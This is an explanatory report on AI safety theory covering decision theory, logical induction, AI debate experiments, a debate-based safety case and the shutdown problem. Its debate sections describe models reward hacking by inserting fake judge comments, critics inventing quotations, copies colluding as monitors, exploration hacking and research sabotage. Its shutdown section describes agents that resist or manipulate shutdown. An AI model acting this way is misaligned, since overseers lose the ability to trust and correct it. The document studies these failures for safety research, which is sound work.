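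Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that reasons about itself can fail at a trivial choice. A computer program with access to its own code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

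If there is a proof of the statement "if I take the 5 I get $5, and if I take the 10 I get nothing", the program will find it and take the 5. That makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the 10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if you can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, you can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and a program that searches long enough will find it and take the 5.

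No engineer would build this program, but it illustrates a real problem. To compare its options, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one. If it can prove that it won't take a particular option, as it sometimes may, ordinary logic gives no useful way to work out what would follow from taking it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies related failures in a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as more data to predict. People had usually assumed that this version would fail, but hadn't proved it.

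### A stock market for theorems

Probability theory also works poorly for a reasoner with limited time to think. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, because both follow from arithmetic. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give 7 a probability of about 10 percent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to assign such probabilities and improve them over time.

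"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability that it is. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one a day and, once the statement is proved, gain 50 cents every day after that. The market is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit it. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

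The main theorem is that a computer program can generate the prices of such a market. The program combines all the efficient traders into one large firm, with a limited budget for each, and then looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. The hard cases are statements about their own price, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If traders bought at any price below 50 cents, where the statement is true, and sold at any other price, where it is false, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders smoothly as the price moves, so that at some price they neither buy nor sell.

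As a result, a logical inductor's probabilities eventually settle down and become consistent with one another. They can also become accurate before a proof is available. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. A logical inductor will learn the pattern and, by about day *n*, become nearly certain that it holds for input *n*, even if running the program on that input would take millions of days. If distant digits of pi really are hard to predict, it will settle on a probability of about 10 percent that a given one is a 7.

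This guarantee is similar to minimax in that it holds against every efficient trader, so nobody has to forecast which traders will appear. But Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal", and they don't specify it because it depends on details such as the order in which the program lists the traders. They also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait before the probabilities are accurate. A program that could do so could also determine whether any given statement has a proof, which logicians know to be impossible.

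An impractical ideal can still suggest practical methods. AIXI builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is also impossible to run, but the theory's basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped their work would also lead to practical methods. They suggested trying a small market with simple traders and approximate prices, but had not tested one.

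Logical induction also doesn't solve the problem for the program with the two bills. It may assign sensible probabilities while a question is open, but the theorem guarantees nothing about "what if" questions whose conditions have already been proved false.

### One box or two

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about an agent whom others can predict. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

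A causal decision theorist considers only what the choice can cause. If the closed box is full with probability *c*, taking it alone is worth *c* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *c* is, so the causal theorist takes both.

An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

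The same habit leads to a bad choice in the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential theorist who would enjoy a cigarette refuses it because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though refusing can't remove the lesion.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) wanted a rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Under their rule, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision calculation. The predictor in Newcomb's problem used a model of that calculation, so a different output would have meant a different prediction. The lesion involves no such model, so smoking doesn't change the agent's chance of cancer.

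| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |

All three maximize expected utility, but they calculate it differently. If *V* is the payoff, *A* the action and *F* the output of the agent's decision procedure, the evidential theorist maximizes E[*V* | *A* = *a*], the causal theorist E[*V* | do(*A* = *a*)], and the functional theorist E[*V* | do(*F* = *a*)]. "Do" means setting one variable and recalculating only the variables that depend on it.

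The idea resembles commitment in Schelling's theory of bargaining. A causal theorist would gladly sign a binding promise to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, and a functional theorist acts as though she had already signed. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests interpreting the whole theory as a form of commitment, because the argument between its supporters and academic philosophers has stalled.

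### A bomb in the left-hand box

Much of that argument is about cases in which the agent can already see the result of the prediction. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because if your decision procedure chose left, she would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

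A defender can reply that going left is a good policy if you judge it before the prediction. People who go left meet a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise save $100, so going right is the better policy only for someone who values their life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill answers that you are no longer choosing a policy, because you can already see the bomb.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the published version of a referee's report, Schwarz makes the same complaint about someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. He also asks what an engineer should build, and would choose a causal agent that cares about others. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, suppose A cares about B's sentence as much as A's own. A's silence then reduces the total sentence from ten years to two if B stays silent, and leaves it at ten if B talks. A can therefore stay silent without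 any new decision theory. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise.

The more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory is that nobody knows how to work out what depends on a decision procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps their largest open problem. If the procedure outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that anything follows from such a falsehood, which is also why the program with the two bills went wrong. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor hasn't modeled your reasoning at all, so under the theory it seems you should take both boxes.

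In practice, someone must draw a diagram of what depends on what before anyone can calculate with the theory. Dalkey had the same experience with his nuclear war models, where the game was solvable once someone had supplied the payoffs. The problem persists, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) observes that the field still lacks a common modeling language and that researchers often don't spell out what it means for a decision theory to perform well.

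### The case for theory first

Soares and Fallenstein never expected ideal agents to be practical. They compared their work with the early theory of chess programs. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can do that, but it would be hard to trust a practical method without knowing what ideal solution it approximates.

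They also thought testing was not enough for systems whose mistakes could be catastrophic. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The resulting circuit passed the test, but in a way that no simplified model of it would have predicted.

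The weak point of the chess analogy is that chess has known rules. Shannon could define a perfect move because everyone agreed on what the pieces do and what counts as winning. Wohlstetter complained about formal games because the real doubts usually concern the rules, and this is also true of AI. The program with the two bills has a written goal, a list of actions and a procedure for choosing. A language model has billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody wrote a utility function into them. A theorem about agents that maximize expected utility applies to such a model only if training happens to have produced something close to such an agent.

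One part of agent foundations fits current systems better. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search through a rich enough set of possible programs may find one that itself pursues a goal, which may differ from the designer's. Such a program would have a reason to look well-behaved. Training a language model is a search of this kind. Engineers can learn from the warning what to look for, but it comes without a theorem about how likely the problem is.

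According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI renamed its original agenda "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second one on value alignment, which it planned to pursue in parallel. Related theory now has support elsewhere, including from the British government. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for work on how strategic AI systems will reveal information, how limits on computing affect their choices, and how programs that can read one another's code might cooperate or collude.

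UK AISI is careful about the theorems its agenda borrows. For example, the economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that simple linear contracts, which pay an agent a fixed share of what it produces, are best when the employer doesn't know what actions the agent can take. UK AISI notes that the proof assumes no available action would severely harm the employer. This assumption rules out sabotage, which is what someone supervising a powerful AI system worries about.

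### Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers can test whether a language model has consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models' stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single utility function. They found that more capable models were more consistent, and concluded that value systems emerge in models without anyone designing them.

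A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function. Consistent preferences are informative because they rarely arise by chance. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a model that answered at random would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts. Expected utility theory also makes predictions about gambles. If A is worth 1, B 0.6 and C 0, the model should prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. A model could rank all ten outcomes consistently and still get this wrong, so Mazeika and colleagues also examined the expected utility property.

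Preferences may be consistent with one another and still change with how researchers ask about them. Davidson and Marschak raised this problem about people in the 1950s. Payne's war games suggest that it also applies to models, since GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. They gave 15 models, all since superseded, 1,535 scenarios based on simple games, such as a defense minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. When they repeated a sample of scenarios five times with the 13 models still available, cooperation rates varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 8 percentage points. However, the order of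 the options and the framing of the game influenced the models' choices. A model's average behavior can therefore be quite stable on one set of questions but a poor guide to its behavior on another.

The spread from 2 to 98 percent is also a problem for predicting "what an AI would do" from theory alone, since all the models faced the same games and their developers had trained them in broadly similar ways.

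### Copies that watch each other

AI systems could quite often meet something like a Newcomb predictor, though Schwarz may be right that people almost never do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that others can copy an AI system or inspect its code. Some safety proposals use several AI systems to police one another, and rely on each doing better by reporting the others than by covering for them. Copies that reason using functional or evidential decision theory may all cover for one another instead.

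High cooperation in Cobben and colleagues' games does not show that a model reasons this way. The rival in their example is another country's government, and a model may cooperate because, like Schwarz's agent, it cares about the total result. A better test would keep the payoffs fixed and change only what the model knows about its opponent.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) takes this approach and reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34 percent of the time. Some questions are about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy, while others test understanding, such as whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If Alice is an evidential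 theorist, she should, because with her eyes open she would take both boxes, so the predictor would probably leave the second one empty. With the mask on, she faces the original problem, takes one box and probably gets a million dollars.

An engineer can use this without deciding which theory is correct. If models cooperate more when they believe they are dealing with a copy of themselves, a copy is a riskier monitor than a different model, and the engineer can measure how much riskier.

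### When proofs become cheap

When MIRI wrote its agenda, proving theorems took a few specialists years of work. AI systems can now prove hard theorems too, so proofs require much less work from specialists.

This should help agent foundations wherever researchers already have a precise question. In 2013 Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to mathematical statements. Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program could approximate it, so researchers looked for other definitions. If an AI system can produce a proof like that overnight, researchers can try many more definitions and discard the bad ones sooner.

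But many of the program's problems are requests for a definition. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to formally define the learning problem for an agent inside its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle in their field was that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". A system that proves theorems needs a statement to prove, so it is little help to researchers who don't yet know what to state. RAND's analysts had the same trouble with the specification problem, which faster computers did not solve.

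An AI system could propose definitions too, but they would be harder to check than proofs. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions even if an untrustworthy system wrote the proof. It can't confirm that a formal definition of "accepts correction" captures what people mean by the words, or that a trained model satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought it unsafe to hand them to a machine that might have reasons to deceive its programmers. That concern is weaker for proofs that are easy to produce and check, but it still largely applies to definitions.

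## AI debate: from a complexity theorem to training and safety cases

Most of what people want from an AI system, such as research advice or a large change to a program, comes without a proof that a computer could check, and even an expert may not be able to judge it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a second AI system to attack the first one's answer. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. Both systems learn to win this zero-sum game.

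In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The traveler can decide the debate by judging that last point, without comparing everything about Alaska and Bali. After training, engineers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, because a system that expects a challenge should start with an answer that can survive one. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

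### What a weak judge could settle

Irving and colleagues supported their claim with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

Alone, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater may propose an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a very large sudoku. If a second debater may object, an answer stands only when no possible objection defeats it, which lets the judge settle harder questions. The theorem is that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve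 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can replace a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges that count. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second range, then 14 to 15, and finally 15 itself. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 steps would be enough, and the judge would still test only one number.

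Bob won because he knew the true count in every range. Nobody can compute those counts for very large ranges, but the theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and so have unlimited computing power. It also proves only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, and that judge never makes a mistake, whereas engineers have to use the human judges available. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and said that experiments would have to show whether debate works with people.

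According to Quanta Magazine, language models were still too weak for such experiments, so Irving and colleagues tried a toy version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, which made lying harder than in ordinary language.

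### A flaw that neither side can find

Experiments with human debaters, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020, exposed a weakness in the scheme. A dishonest debater could build an "obfuscated argument", which both sides knew contained an error that neither could locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with factoring. Suppose a number is the product of two different secret primes, each 300 digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She argues that nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it, and splits that range into ten parts. Exactly one part contains a factor. Bob knows that Alice is wrong, but to show which part contains the factor he would have to find it, and no publicly known method can do that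 in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then splits the part he chose into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that he has picked the right part every time is one in a thousand.

The judge can't solve this by siding with anyone who claims there is a hidden flaw, because a dishonest critic could make the same claim about a long, sound argument. The theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that Bob can factor any number.

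This failure changed the theory. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that, when debaters have limited computing power, an honest one can win efficiently even against a much more powerful opponent. They required a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, so that the opponent has to find a bad step in a finished text. Alice couldn't use her trick under this rule, because she would have to write out a separate check for every number in the range.

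The new rules gave up much of what had made debate attractive. In a debate about a large change to a program, the programmer would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. Many arguments are too long to explain in full, and the original proposal was meant to handle them by exploring only one branch.

### Putting odds on each step

Prover-estimator debate restores the branching. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge, and Alice earns points only if she has correctly identified the direction of Bob's errors.

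In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the ten parts has a 90 percent chance of being free of factors. Suppose Alice picks a part at random and says that 90 percent is too low. When the truth is revealed, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that she has picked the part with the factor. Her average gain is zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9), so hiding the flaw from both herself and Bob no longer helps her.

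An honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can undermine a good argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she can still win if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*.

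Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works, and an argument concludes that most of the studies do. Five of the 20 would have to be wrong to produce a tie, and *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of error, errors can overturn the conclusion at most 4 percent of the time. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, *ρ* is 100, and a 1 percent chance of error in each step could overturn it every time. Under the new rules, an honest prover who has only an argument of the second kind will probably lose. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because Bob can still defeat false arguments when stability fails.

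Brown-Cohen and colleagues say Bob needs computing effort comparable to Alice's, but this holds only if she makes few claims at a time. Their bound on his effort includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The payoff they guarantee to an honest Alice also shrinks with every level of the argument. With a *ρ* of 4 and nine levels, it is about a millionth of the largest reward in the final round. Noisy judgments could easily obscure such a small incentive during training.

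In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on this kind of debate, but the models did not learn the honest strategies. Instead, they exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled on play that gave the judge no useful information. Guan and Hou concluded that "equilibrium incentives do not reliably translate into learnable equilibria". Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes what the best strategies are but not whether training will find them.

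### Who benefits from hearing both sides

Most early experiments with language models used questions about long stories. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), for example, the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. But in other experiments, debate helped less when the judge could read the whole story, so some of the benefit probably came from the debaters finding the relevant passage.

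In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that advantage by letting the judge see everything. A stronger model answered programming or logic problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer. In the debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognizing correct and incorrect answers equally.

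| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

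In the last pair, debate made no difference even though the debater's solve rate was 13 percentage points higher than the judge's. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. They tested only five pairs, so this is still a hypothesis, though a promising one. An engineer can at least test both conditions before relying on a debate.

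They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the theorem, extra rounds let a weak judge settle harder problems. But the debaters in this experiment argued in ordinary prose and didn't divide the problem into smaller and smaller claims, so the result is little evidence about whether dividing it that way would help.

The best recent evidence on debate with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which collected 507 judgments about little-known science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is a real improvement, though guessing would give 50 percent. In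 the consultancy condition, where one system argued for an assigned statement that was false half the time, accuracy fell from 51 to 49 percent. Elasky and colleagues avoided assigned positions because forcing a consultant to defend a falsehood makes the consultancy baseline look worse.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

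Carro and colleagues also tested an idea from theory. Voudouris and colleagues had shown in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and suggested that a diverse jury might help. Weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

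Judging finished debates is easier than using the verdicts as a training reward, because a model in training can search for whatever persuades the judge. Learning to earn the reward without doing the task properly is called reward hacking. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment looked for reward hacking without training a model. They generated 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, then studied what happened as they selected the answers and critiques the judge scored best for each side. This fast substitute for training serves much the same purpose as the simple game in Dalkey's model family, though it still cost about $500 a question.

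On programming problems, answers selected to please the judge won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques, as a minimax calculation would, brought no clear further benefit. The experiment used only 28 selected questions, and tougher critics may matter more when the model writing the answers has had stronger training.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the full training at Google DeepMind for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the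 final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy.

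The lasting accuracy is more useful than the small two-point gain. Engineers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

The critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In early runs with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of 50 to 150 words, which came from trial and error, not the theory. They think critics will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them. In a similar experiment they discuss, accuracy rose, but the critic also raised more spurious objections.

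They also tested whether the critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. At least with this judge, that was harder than learning to recognize the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

One solution and one critique make a two-round game in the terms of the 2018 theorem. Nobody has yet shown that training works for the long, branching debates that let a weak judge settle much harder problems. Kenton and colleagues also used mathematics because they could check the answers, but engineers most need debate for questions whose answers they can't check.

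### A safety case with empty boxes

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute set out the further conditions that would have to hold before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their example is a hypothetical AI system that does AI research inside a company and might try to sabotage that research, for example by faking results. It works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, outputs something like a research paper, and is then reset.

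The argument has four main claims. The first is that training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible. The second is that a system that plays that well gives mostly correct answers. The third is that its answers will stay mostly correct during use. The fourth is that, in this setting, a small number of wrong answers can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues break these into smaller claims and describe what would support each one.

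| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Good enough debaters can exist with realistic computing power | A theorem |
| Training has stopped improving the debaters | Observation of the training run |
| The debaters have found the best strategies, not just a place to get stuck | Weak theoretical evidence, and a guarantee nobody knows how to give |
| A debate gives nearly the same result as exploring every argument | A theorem |
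| Exploring every argument would lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Future trial debates |
| Small errors don't change the conclusion (stability) | Left blank |
| Error rates stay low during use | Continued training |
| Sabotage would take more bad actions than the system can get away with | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation |

The missing guarantee concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. A debater might be able to raise a strong objection but never do so, and the training run would look the same as if no such objection existed. Buhl and colleagues admit that they consider this the main danger mostly on "a hunch", and they left that evidence box blank too.

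Even the theorems were less secure than the table suggests. The sketch appeared before the paper on prover-estimator debate, and the first version of that paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake, so the proof now holds, but a developer who had relied on the first version would have had a gap in the part of the argument that looked most certain.

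In the final calculation, a low error rate is reassuring only if something also prevents errors from clustering. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1 percent of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The average is only one bad action per run, but that could mean every action is bad in one run out of a thousand and none are bad in the others. Resetting the data center stops errors from building up across runs but doesn't prevent a cluster within one.

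Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They used its gaps to choose research problems, and the sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers borrowed the safety case from industries such as aviation but have mostly treated it as a justification to present at deployment, whereas engineers in those industries use it throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly answers this objection because it has guided research before anyone has built the system it describes, but it gives little guidance on how a developer should change the design if one of the claims turns out to be false.

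## Shutdown: from decision theorems to a training reward

Debate relies on people to judge an AI system's answers. If the system goes wrong anyway, those people may want to switch it off. An agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to interfere, because it can achieve more of its goal by staying on. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that would remove this reason.

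Soares and colleagues called this the shutdown problem. The agent should shut down when its operators press a button, and it should neither stop them from pressing it nor cause them to. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. While the button is unpressed, the agent should do its job well. The researchers wanted a small, exact example of a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that accepts correction from its programmers. They did not expect engineers to fit real systems with such a button.

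### Paying an agent to shut down

One approach is to give the agent some utility for shutting down on command. Suppose the agent values its work at 10 and shutting down at *s*, and there is a 50 percent chance that the operators will press the shutdown button. The agent could give up 1 unit of work to cut that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent.

| Option | Expected utility | Best when |
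|---|---|---|
| Prevent the pressing | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*s* | *s* is below 7.75 |
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*s* | *s* is between 7.75 and 10.25 |
| Cause the pressing | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*s* | *s* is above 10.25 |

If the agent lost only 0.1 units by interfering, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. The agent's prospects also change as it works, so the right value of *s* may change. An agent that wants to shut down but can't reach the button might do damage to make the operators press it.

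Soares and colleagues then examined a technique from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, that keeps adjusting the shutdown payoff to equal whatever the agent expects if the button isn't pressed. The agent then has no reason to give up work to make a press more or less likely. But it can still gain by choosing the circumstances in which the button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed. The adjustment then gives it 10 for shutting down as well, so it builds the arm.

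The technique also fails when the agent writes software for other machines, such as the cranes on a building site. The agent would not go to the slightest trouble to make the cranes obey the shutdown command, because the adjustment compensates it for any loss if they disobey. Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open".

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a different goal. The robot tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants, so it can learn something when the person reaches for the switch. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

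Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

A real overseer makes mistakes. If she errs with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*, so *e* must be below 0.4 for deferring to be better than acting. The same calculation gives a different limit for a more confident robot.

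| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring beats acting if the overseer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

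The last row gives the main objection to the approach. A robot that is certain of its values gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer and loses by deferring to a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that even a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may lack a fact about the world, such as that somebody is inside the building she wants demolished. They also advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

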